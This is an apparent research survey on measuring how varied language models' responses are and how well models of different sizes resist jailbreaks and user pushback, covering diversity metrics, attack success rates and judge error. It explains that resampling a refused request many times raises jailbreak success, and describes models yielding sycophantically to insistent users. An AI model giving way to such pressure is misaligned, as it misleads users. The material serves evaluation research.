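# Response diversity and robustness of language models of different sizes under adversarial prompts

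## Model size, adversarial prompts and repeated sampling

A language model can give a different response each time it receives the same prompt. Response diversity is how much those responses differ in content. Robustness is how well the model keeps its intended behaviour when someone writes a prompt to defeat that behaviour or keeps pushing the model to abandon it. Researchers usually study the two separately, but sending the same hard prompt a hundred times each to a small model and a larger one from the same family can test both. Do the larger model's responses vary less, and does it keep its intended behaviour more often?

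Most studies of model size measure either response diversity or adversarial robustness, but not both. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, sampled twenty models on open-ended, non-adversarial requests, such as telling a riddle, and found that larger models within a family often gave fewer distinct answers. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. They found that, without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust, but they did not measure how varied the responses were. Neither study shows that large models are both uniform and fragile, and the two results cannot be combined to show it because the models, prompts and tasks differ.

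### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A decoder picks a token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so a model and a prompt together define a probability distribution over all possible responses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of twenty tokens. Researchers can't list every response, so they estimate the shape of the distribution by sampling from it, often ten or twenty times per prompt.

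Temperature, written T, is the main control on how the decoder samples tokens. The decoder divides every logit by T before applying softmax. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) expresses the same operation in terms of probabilities, raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent at T = 1, they have roughly 91, 7 and 2 per cent at T = 0.5, and roughly 52, 28 and 20 per cent at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100 per cent, which amounts to greedy decoding, or always picking that token.

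Two other settings exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold p. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both as attempts to preserve diversity without drawing too often from the extreme tail of the distribution, where incoherent text comes from.

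Decoding settings can affect diversity as much as the choice of model does. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared the diversity of generated continuations with that of the training text. OLMo-3-7B's continuations were less diverse by about 33 per cent under greedy decoding, 16 per cent under nucleus sampling and 12 per cent under sampling from the full distribution. Diversity figures are therefore hard to interpret without their decoding settings, and hard to compare when those settings differ.

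A low temperature can make a model's answers look more consistent than its underlying probabilities would suggest. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked each model the same survey question about the same imagined respondent ten times at T = 0.2. On one of two items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.970 and 0.972 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.600. At that temperature, a one-token answer with a 70 per cent probability comes up 99.8 per cent of the time, so a model can agree with itself almost perfectly while still giving other answers substantial probability. But all three models ran at the same temperature, so it cannot explain why GPT-5.4-mini's answers varied more.

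Some variation between runs has causes other than sampling. Decoders draw tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, and fixing its starting value, the seed, makes a run repeatable if everything else stays the same. On commercial services, other conditions often change. Hydari and Iqbal list several factors that can shift the probabilities before any token is drawn, including other requests in the same batch, low-level numerical routines and unannounced changes of model version. Users usually cannot remove these effects by setting a seed.

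### How training shapes the distribution

Developers build an assistant in stages, and every stage adjusts the same parameters. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Pachocki (2026) describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions or declining them.

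Models learn those habits in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with responses worth imitating. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and shifts probability from the worse response to the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that reinforcement learning teaches models skills such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

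Not every model goes through every stage, and safety training can happen at different stages. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, followed a published recipe that introduces its safety examples during supervised fine-tuning. They then ran direct preference optimisation, a common form of the second method, and stopped before reinforcement learning because the recipe's two reinforcement-learning stages add no safety data. All the stages reshape the same distribution, so a stage that teaches refusal can also change how varied the refusals are. Post-training also often makes outputs less varied, for reasons that have more to do with its objectives than with model size.

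### What "size" means

Model size usually means the number of parameters, the trained weights in the network. One count is enough for a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token. A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through only a fraction of its weights, so it has both a total and an active count. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters with 32 billion active, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. It is about fourteen times as large as the dense Qwen2.5-72B by total count but less than half as large by active count, so its position on a chart of robustness against size depends heavily on which count the chart uses.

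Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is a third measure. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six operations per parameter per training token. Howe and colleagues report that two of their models, Pythia 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, were trained on about 300 billion and 18 trillion tokens respectively. The models have similar parameter counts, but by this estimate Qwen2.5 14B took about seventy times as much compute to train.

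Compute predicts a model's capability less well than it used to. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute and predicted capability fairly well, according to Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies*. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and post-training for reasoning. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss (the error in next-token prediction), but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index.

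None of these numbers is public for most commercial models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) notes that laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train and that outside estimates have typically been too high. Within a day, in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov had lowered a guess for the Opus 4 models by almost a third, from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion. Even informed estimates are therefore too unstable to serve well as the horizontal axis of a graph.

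For closed models, the only remaining indicator of size is the product tier. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), for example, compares GPT-5.4-nano with GPT-5.4, a higher-tier model of the same generation. Such a comparison ranks the models but does not show how much they differ in size, and outsiders cannot check whether the two were trained the same way.

Open model families are therefore the best models for studying the effects of size. Pythia has ten models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public dataset with a consistent architecture. Qwen2.5 ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and is much more capable, but its training data has not been released and its post-training had several stages. Zhang and colleagues restricted part of their size analysis to the open Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models because those parameter counts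 are public. However, their Llama 3 series combines models from releases 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, so differences between releases could be mistaken for effects of size.

Comparisons across model families provide even weaker evidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured how much rewording or reordering prompts changed the accuracy of ten models, and concluded that parameter count is a poor proxy for this stability between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The results clustered more by family than by size, but with only one or two models per family, the study could not separate the effect of family from that of the training recipe.

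Random differences between training runs affect robustness, even within one model family. Chang and colleagues took 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset, and gave them all the same safety training. They then sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from two runs that used the same data and differed only in random seed. The data accounted for 49 per cent of the variance between models in overall failure rate, and the pretraining run for another 32 per cent, both with wide intervals. A study that compares one small checkpoint with one large one may therefore attribute some of this random variation to size.

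### Jailbreaks and other kinds of pressure

An adversarial prompt is an input that a person writes, or a search program optimises, to make a model depart from its trained behaviour. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, which tries to elicit content the developer trained the model to refuse. For example, if a developer trained a bookseller's assistant to keep the endings of detective novels secret, a jailbreak would be a disguised request that gets it to name the murderer. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed.

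Other inputs contain no hidden harmful request but still move a model away from a correct or trained answer. The simplest is user pushback, where a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia but may give way when the user repeatedly insists on Sydney. A user can also state the mistaken belief at the outset, as in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026). That study also tested an instruction meant to counter deference to the user and, as a check, regenerated answers to 100 questions ten times. With reasoning switched off, the instruction moved answers from correct to uncertain at a rate of 19.4 per cent for DeepSeek and 26.4 per cent for Doubao, and from correct to wrong at only 5.2 and 4.4 per cent. A study's main robustness figure can therefore change considerably depending on whether it counts a shift from correct to uncertain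 as a loss of robustness.

Competing instructions conflict with something the model learned in training. For example, a user tells the model never to say "I don't know" and then asks what a particular baker in medieval Ghent ate one Tuesday morning. Misleading examples create a similar conflict without an explicit instruction, as when a prompt labels apple, pear and cherry as vegetables and asks for the label for plum. The intended behaviour is less clear in these cases than in jailbreaks. A developer plainly wants the bookseller's assistant to keep its secret, but developers also train models to follow instructions and continue patterns, and a user who labels fruit as vegetables may be playing a game. The researcher has to decide which trained behaviour counts as intended.

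Model size may not affect robustness to every kind of adversarial pressure in the same direction, so a result about one kind should not be assumed to hold for the others. In a review of earlier work, Howe and colleagues cite one study in which larger models were generally harder for human testers to break, and another in which attacks that used examples in the prompt often worked better on larger models with longer context windows.

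### Diversity and robustness are separate

Suppose the bookseller's assistant receives the same disguised request twenty times. Its responses could fall into any of four patterns.

| | Firm | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Keeps the secret every time, with different explanations and different suggestions of what to read instead | Gives the ending away in many forms: a summary, a hint that settles it, a mock newspaper report |
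| Uniform | Returns the same one-line refusal twenty times | Returns nearly the same spoiler twenty times |

An observer cannot infer a model's column from its row. A model's diversity on ordinary prompts also does not determine its row under attack, since a model might write twenty different riddles but always refuse with the same sentence.

Response diversity and robustness overlap when a model refuses a prompt in some samples and complies in others. An attacker can exploit this variation by asking again. A model that always refuses or always complies does not vary in this way, however much its wording changes. If each sample has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving the ending away, twenty samples will include at least one spoiler about 64 per cent of the time. A test with one response per prompt would most likely show a refusal.

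## Measuring how varied a model's responses are

Ten customers ask the bookseller's assistant to recommend a detective novel for a train journey. It recommends *The Moonstone* nine times and *The Hound of the Baskervilles* once. Counting the different answers gives two, the same as if it had recommended each book five times, although an even split is more varied. Researchers therefore also use measures that account for how often each answer appears.

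Shannon entropy is the most common of these measures. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of responses that give a particular answer and the sum is over all the answers. Entropy is zero when every response gives the same answer, and it rises as the responses spread more evenly over more answers. The share of matching pairs falls as the responses become more varied. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and if nine responses give one answer and the tenth gives another, 36 of those pairs match.

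| Ten responses | Distinct answers | Entropy | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of one answer, one of another | 2 | 0.47 bits | 80% |
| Five of each of two answers | 2 | 1 bit | 44% |
| Two of each of five answers | 5 | 2.32 bits | 11% |

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which is about 1.4 for the nine-one split, 2 for the five-five split and 5 for the five pairs.

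All these calculations require first deciding which responses match. This is easy when the responses are book titles, but it is the main difficulty when they are paragraphs of free prose. The measures in use differ mainly in their criterion for a match.

### Word overlap

The simplest measures compare words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n pools all the responses to a prompt and computes

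distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

A score near 1 means that the responses rarely repeat phrases. Self-BLEU instead measures repetition by comparing each response with the model's other responses. It uses BLEU, a machine translation score for how many of a text's n-grams also appear in a reference text. A high average self-BLEU means low diversity.

Both measures depend on wording and can miss differences in content. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, illustrate this with two sets of five replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies in the first set differ in meaning, from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?", while those in the second all mean that nothing much happened. Distinct-1, which counts single words, is 0.88 for the first set and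 0.80 for the second. With pairs of words, the scores are 1.00 and 0.93.

Tevet and Berant then tested the measures on a larger scale. They asked crowdworkers to write five responses with different content, and then to pick one and reword it five times. Using distinct-n with the best cutoff, the two kinds of set could be distinguished 67 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Using ratings by other people, they could be distinguished 81 to 95 per cent of the time. When Tevet and Berant varied sampling temperature instead, distinct-n followed the temperature more closely than the human ratings did. They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a response, at least in the older models they used.

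Distinct-n also penalizes long responses, because they inevitably reuse common words. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct, which divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random drawing. If the responses contain C n-grams in total and V different n-grams are possible, the expected number is V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C). The correction removes much of the penalty for length, but the score still does not measure content.

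### Embedding similarity

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For k responses to one prompt, the usual measure is the average over all pairs:

mean similarity = sum of the cosine similarities of all pairs ÷ (k(k − 1)/2)

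Some papers subtract the result from 1 so that higher scores mean more diversity.

Embeddings capture content better than word counts do. In Tevet and Berant's test, the best embedding measure distinguished varied content from reworded content 79 to 90 per cent of the time. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) proposes a newer measure, based on how improbable each response is under a language model given the other responses. On the task where this measure did best, it reached 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for sentence embeddings.

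Diversity measures based on word counts and on embeddings can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 stories per prompt from a base model and from a post-trained version of it. Length-adjusted word diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the post-trained model, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The post-trained model's stories were more varied in wording but more similar in content. Reporting only one of these measures would omit half of the result and could mislead readers.

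Embeddings also reflect features other than content. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), an embedding measure ranked the model ernie-4.5 as the clearest outlier in content. On inspection, the distance came from verbosity and formatting. When Parikh limited every model to one word, ernie-4.5 fell in the more conventional half.

Embedding-based diversity scores can also miss contradictions between responses. Karouzos and colleagues added a classifier that checks whether one response contradicts another. On prompts about contested values, one post-trained model's embedding diversity was 78 per cent lower than the base model's, yet its responses contradicted one another more often than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether the model was expressing several positions or was incoherent.

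The Vendi score, which Karouzos and colleagues also report, turns the table of pairwise similarities into an effective number of different responses. It is 1 when all the responses are identical and k when none of the k responses resembles another. The score is easier to interpret than an average cosine, but errors in the embeddings still affect it.

Human ratings are the usual check on automatic diversity measures, but they can be biased by the quality of the text. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories, and the paper's purpose-built diversity score matched their ranking of the methods better than cosine distance did. People still rated one method as less diverse than the automatic score did, possibly because its stories were poor. Tevet and Berant had seen the same tendency in their pilots, so they asked raters to judge quality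 separately first and then ignore it when rating diversity.

### Counting functionally different answers

In NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues treat two responses as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one response.

To apply this definition automatically, they labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79 per cent of the remaining 100 pairs, although the paper's appendix gives 71 per cent. The classifier sorts responses one at a time. It compares each new response with a randomly chosen member of every existing class, puts it in the first class that matches, and starts a new class if none does. The score, distinct_k, is the number of classes among k responses:

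distinct_k = |{c₁, c₂, …, c_k}|

where cᵢ is the class of the i-th response. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a close variant, which compares each response with all the earlier ones and divides the number of classes by the number of samples.

A classifier that misjudges a fifth of pairs can distort the count. Suppose it wrongly splits one in five matching pairs and wrongly merges one in five differing pairs, with independent errors. Ten responses that all match would then produce about 2 classes on average instead of 1, and ten that all differ would produce about 5.5 instead of 10. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but distinct_k still seems safer for ranking models than for stating how many different answers a model gave.

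The count also ignores frequency, so it cannot separate the nine-one split from the five-five split. And it rewards variety whether or not the responses are any good. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a companion score that includes quality:

utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × (uᵢ if response i starts a new class, otherwise 0)

Here uᵢ is a quality rating from 1 to 10, and p is the chance that a user asks for another response after reading one, set at 0.8. A model that gives ten different perfect answers scores 10, while one that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores about 2.2, because only the first response adds to the score.

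### Semantic entropy and the single-cluster rate

Semantic entropy groups a model's responses by meaning and uses the model's probabilities to measure how spread out the responses are across those groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, reasoning that a model without the relevant knowledge will give different answers on different tries.

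Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, set out the calculation. The researcher samples n responses and computes each one's overall probability. After rescaling these so that they add up to one, the researcher groups the responses that mean the same thing and adds up the probability in each group. The last step is the entropy formula again, with groups in place of individual responses:

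H = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

where p(C) is the total probability of group C. When a commercial service does not reveal token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can stand in for them, which is how the entropies in the table above come about. The two versions can differ. A long response has a much lower overall probability than a short one, simply because it contains more tokens, so a bare title can outweigh a paragraph recommending another book. Papers also differ in the base of the logarithm, and 0.47 bits becomes 0.33 with natural logarithms.

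Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples agree, even if they agree on a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues report that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Zero is the correct result when measuring diversity, but low entropy is no evidence that a model is right, which is a serious failure for anyone using the measure to detect errors.

The single-cluster rate looks only at this extreme. It is the share of prompts for which all the sampled responses fall into one group:

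single-cluster rate = prompts with exactly one cluster ÷ all prompts

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten responses per question and grouped them mainly by spelling. The method scores two responses by dividing the number of adjacent character pairs they share by the number found in either (Jaccard similarity). Responses that score at least 0.4 join the same cluster. Clusters can also grow by chaining, so responses A and C end up together if both resemble B, even when A and C have little in common.

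The result depends heavily on how responses are grouped. On the same questions, Liu found that all responses fell into a single cluster in 40 per cent of cases when grouped by spelling, and in 79 per cent when grouped by embeddings with a similarity threshold of 0.85. At that threshold, the rate was 78 per cent with one embedding model and 92 per cent with another. Response length can also have a large effect. In a test on 50 questions, the rate fell from 32 to 8 per cent when Liu raised the length limit from 40 to 200 tokens, though on a larger set it was still 33.5 per cent at 200 tokens. A single-cluster rate is therefore hard to interpret without its clustering method, threshold and length limit.

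The single-cluster rate also does not distinguish between degrees of disagreement. It is zero both for a model whose answers split nine to one on every prompt and for a model that never gives the same answer twice.

### Answer-choice surprisal

Parikh avoided the matching problem by asking for one word. The One-Word Census puts prompts such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, eight times each, and after tidying up spelling and plurals it counts two answers as the same only if they are the same word. Its main score, answer-choice surprisal, measures how unlikely a model's answers are given what all the other models answered. For an answer a, the formula is

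s(a) = −log₂ [(count(a) + 1) ÷ (N + V)]

where count(a) is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers seen in that category. Leaving out the model being scored stops it from making its own answers look common. Adding 1 to the count keeps the surprisal finite when no other model gave the answer. A model's score is the average over all its answers.

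Suppose the other 104 models give 832 answers, 790 of them are "oak", and there are twelve different answers in all. Another "oak" then scores 0.09 bits, while an answer that none of those models gave scores about 9.7 bits.

Surprisal measures how much a model's answers differ from other models' answers, not how much they vary among themselves. When Parikh asked Claude Fable 5 to name a cheese, it answered "gouda" all eight times, which is an unusual choice but shows no variation. Parikh therefore reports self-distinctness separately, as the number of different answers divided by the number of samples. In practice the two scores are hard to separate, with a correlation of 0.85 across the models, because a model that samples more widely also gives rare answers more often.

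The score also depends on which models are compared. Adding or removing others can change a model's score even if the model itself stays the same, although Parikh found that leaving out each model's relatives hardly altered the ranking. Limiting answers to one word may also affect which answer models choose. Models asked for a painter in one word mostly chose Picasso, but in free replies they led with Vincent van Gogh, perhaps because Picasso is easier to identify by a single name. The method also cannot show whether two essays make the same argument.

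### Similarity within and between models

Diversity within a model and similarity between models can vary independently. If ten assistants each recommend the same book every time, but no two recommend the same one, each assistant is completely repetitive, yet a customer who consults all ten hears ten different recommendations. If the assistants instead pick at random from the same five books, each one gives varied recommendations, but consulting more of them adds very little.

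*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to measure how similar responses were within one model and between models. The researchers took 100 open-ended prompts from real users and sampled 50 responses per prompt from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Within one model, the average similarity of the responses exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some overlaps were word for word. For example, two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page. A plot of responses to a request for a metaphor about time showed one large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

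A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what varied responses would score. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that responses to randomly paired prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2. But responses to different prompts, such as a metaphor about time and a description of a phone case, differ in topic, vocabulary and format, so almost any two responses to the same prompt would be more alike. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues say that this range shows only the scale and is "not a matched baseline".

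In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them and selected pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median cosine similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. The share that passed the 0.8 threshold was 20 per cent when a language model identified the ideas and 32 per cent when a clustering algorithm did. Two responses can therefore have a high cosine similarity merely because they answer the same question in the same kind of prose.

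A narrower gap remained between same-prompt pairs and pairs of different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2 per cent of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 under a decoding method meant to increase diversity. That is 3.1 times the rate for different ideas as labelled by the language model, and 1.9 times the rate for different ideas as identified by clustering. This comparison could understate convergence, because Schaeffer and colleagues also took their different ideas from model responses, and any style that all the models share within a topic would raise the baseline.

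Such a baseline squeezes the scores into a narrow range, as the recommendation example shows. Suppose that two responses recommending the same book have a similarity of 0.9 and two recommending different books have a similarity of 0.7. The nine-one split would then average 0.86, the five-five split 0.79, the five pairs 0.72 and ten different recommendations 0.70. All the scores from near-uniformity to complete variety would fall between 0.7 and 0.9, and a threshold of 0.8 is in the middle of that range.

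Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed that the responses form two clusters. Of the responses from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2 per cent used the river metaphor and only 3.3 per cent used weaving, while the rest used many other images. In their own sample of 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of responses used the river. These figures contradict the two-cluster description but still support the claim that models converge on this prompt. Responses about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tested, so this prompt makes convergence look stronger than it usually is.

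Even labels can be hard to count, because some models in the newer sample answered with a list of metaphors. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when counting every item, but 1.9 among responses that gave only one. A researcher has to decide whether to treat a list of five ideas as variety or as a single long response.

Rewording the prompt also changed the embeddings more than the ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of dimensions that each model's embeddings occupied rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of ideas, pooled across the models, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a statistically significant change.

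Neither study establishes whether models are less varied than people on these prompts. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so a group of human writers might converge on it too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human responses but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Their reevaluation makes the threshold a less reliable measure of how much models converge, but it leaves good evidence that they do. Parikh's exact matching, which needs no threshold, also finds strong convergence.

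### Applying the measures to refusals

If the bookseller's assistant refuses ten times to name the murderer, each time in different words, distinct-n would be high even though the assistant made the same decision every time. Even distinct_k might exceed 1, because a customer who has read a refusal with no suggestion could still benefit from one that suggests another book.

Measures of text can also group opposite decisions together. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" share 17 of the 21 character pairs found in either sentence, counting spaces and the apostrophe. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.81, so Liu's rule would put them in the same cluster. "I won't give away the ending" and "You'll have to read it to find out" are both refusals, but they score about 0.13 and would be in separate clusters unless other responses linked them.

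Researchers therefore need to label what each response does before they measure how varied the responses are. They can then compute the entropy of the decisions (refusing, complying or doing something in between) and separately measure how much the wording varies among the refusals.

Researchers also have to report the refusal rate alongside decision entropy, because entropy does not show which decision the model favours. Nine refusals and one spoiler give the same entropy, 0.47 bits, as nine spoilers and one refusal. With samples this small, a single labelling error can change the result substantially. If the model refuses all ten times and the researcher mislabels one refusal as a spoiler, the entropy rises from zero to 0.47 bits.

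## Measuring how well a model resists adversarial prompts

Papers use the term "attack success rate" for both the percentage of responses in which an attack succeeds and the percentage of prompts that succeed at least once. For example, a tester sends the bookseller's assistant 100 disguised requests, each for the ending of a different novel, and samples ten responses to each. The assistant gives the ending away in 50 of the 1,000 responses, and those 50 come from 30 of the requests. Its attack success rate is therefore 5 per cent per response and 30 per cent per prompt.

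### Attempts and prompts

The per-attempt rate is the share of all responses that show the unwanted behaviour. The per-prompt rate counts a prompt as broken if any of its k responses shows it. If each response has an independent probability p of succeeding, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so the per-prompt rate rises with k even when the model stays the same.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving attacks different numbers of attempts can badly distort a comparison between them. An earlier study had reported that one attack succeeded on 89 per cent of prompts against Llama 2 13B Chat and a rival attack on 31 per cent. The first figure was based on the highest-scoring of 392 responses to each prompt, while the second was based on a single response. With 392 attempts, a prompt that succeeds 1 per cent of the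 time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeating an undisguised request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 such requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2, and got at least one success on 83 per cent of them. The study that introduced those requests had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreaks, though it used a different judge. Many of the requests were also fairly innocent. Chouldechova and colleagues found that compliance would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities, so a "success" on the other nine is little evidence about robustness.

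Per-prompt rates also depend on both robustness and response diversity. In a related experiment, the per-attempt rate stayed near 20 per cent across most decoding settings, while the per-prompt rate over 49 samples rose with temperature.

### Counting only prompts the model handled before the attack

Howe and colleagues count an attack as successful only on prompts that the model had handled correctly beforehand:

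conditional attack success rate = prompts handled correctly before the attack but not after ÷ prompts handled correctly before

Howe and colleagues point out that, without this condition, a mistake on an attacked prompt could reflect either a lack of robustness or a lack of ability. The distinction matters most for small models. On a set of plainly harmful questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B refused about 56 per cent before any attack, and the 14-billion-parameter version refused 98 per cent. An attack that had no effect would therefore have a success rate of about 44 per cent on the small model and 2 per cent on the large one, while the conditional rate would be zero for both.

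The drawback is that each model is then tested on different prompts. The small model is tested only on those it could already refuse, which may be the most obviously harmful ones. Researchers can instead use only the prompts that every model handled, but this leaves fewer prompts and can change the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to pushback. Moving a formatting instruction made Qwen2.5-3B give in more often, by 14.3 percentage points on the 42 questions it had answered correctly and by 19.0 points on the 36 of those that a second model had also answered correctly.

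Testing each prompt only once before an attack can also mislead if the model's responses vary. Suppose a model has a 56 per cent chance of refusing each harmful prompt, and a researcher tests the attack only on prompts the model refused the first time. The model would answer about 44 per cent of these even if they were sent again unchanged, and a careless reader would attribute those answers to the attack. Repeating the unchanged prompts as a control would show how many answers to expect without the attack.

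### The log-odds shift

Models of different sizes usually start from different rates, which makes the effect of an attack hard to compare. In this made-up example, the same attack hits two models:

| | Before | Under attack | Increase in points | Ratio | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 5% | 25% | 20 | 5.0 | 1.85 |
| Small model | 40% | 81% | 41 | 2.0 | 1.86 |

The attack looks twice as effective against the small model when measured in percentage points, but more effective against the large one when measured as a ratio. The starting rate limits how large the ratio can be, since a rate that starts at 40 per cent can grow at most 2.5-fold.

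The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19 and 25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds, and the log-odds shift is

s = ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

where p₁ is the rate before the attack and p₂ the rate under it. Both models shift by about 1.85, which means that the attack multiplied the odds of failure by a little over six in each case. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, uses this measure for twelve models whose increases ranged from 7.6 to 59.0 points but whose log-odds shifts all fell between 1.7 and 2.9.

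The scale suits attacks that push every model equally hard, whatever its starting failure rate. Huang and Cai (2026) chose it in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* for a similar reason: on the probability scale, the same push looks weaker on questions where a model almost never or almost always changes its answer. But the shift does not measure harm, so a developer deciding which model to deploy needs the number of extra failures, which in the example is 41 per hundred prompts for the small model and 20 for the large one.

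Log-odds are also imprecise near zero. With n prompts in each condition, and treating the two conditions as independent, the standard error is approximately

√(1 / (n p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1 / (n p₂(1 − p₂)))

If a model fails on 1.8 per cent of 400 plain prompts and 12.6 per cent of 400 attacked ones, the shift in its log-odds of failure is 2.06, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.8 either way. The shift has no finite value if the model never fails on the plain prompts.

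### Judge error

Few researchers can read every response, so most rely on a judge, usually another language model. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it catches. Its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly calls successes. Together they determine the rate that the researcher observes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

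Solving for the true rate gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, an observed rate of 10 per cent corresponds to a true rate of about 6 per cent, and an observed 60 per cent to about 65 per cent. The judge's errors therefore shrink a gap of 59 points to 50. Low observed rates are the least reliable, since false positives alone could account for a rate of 4 per cent, for which the formula returns a negative number.

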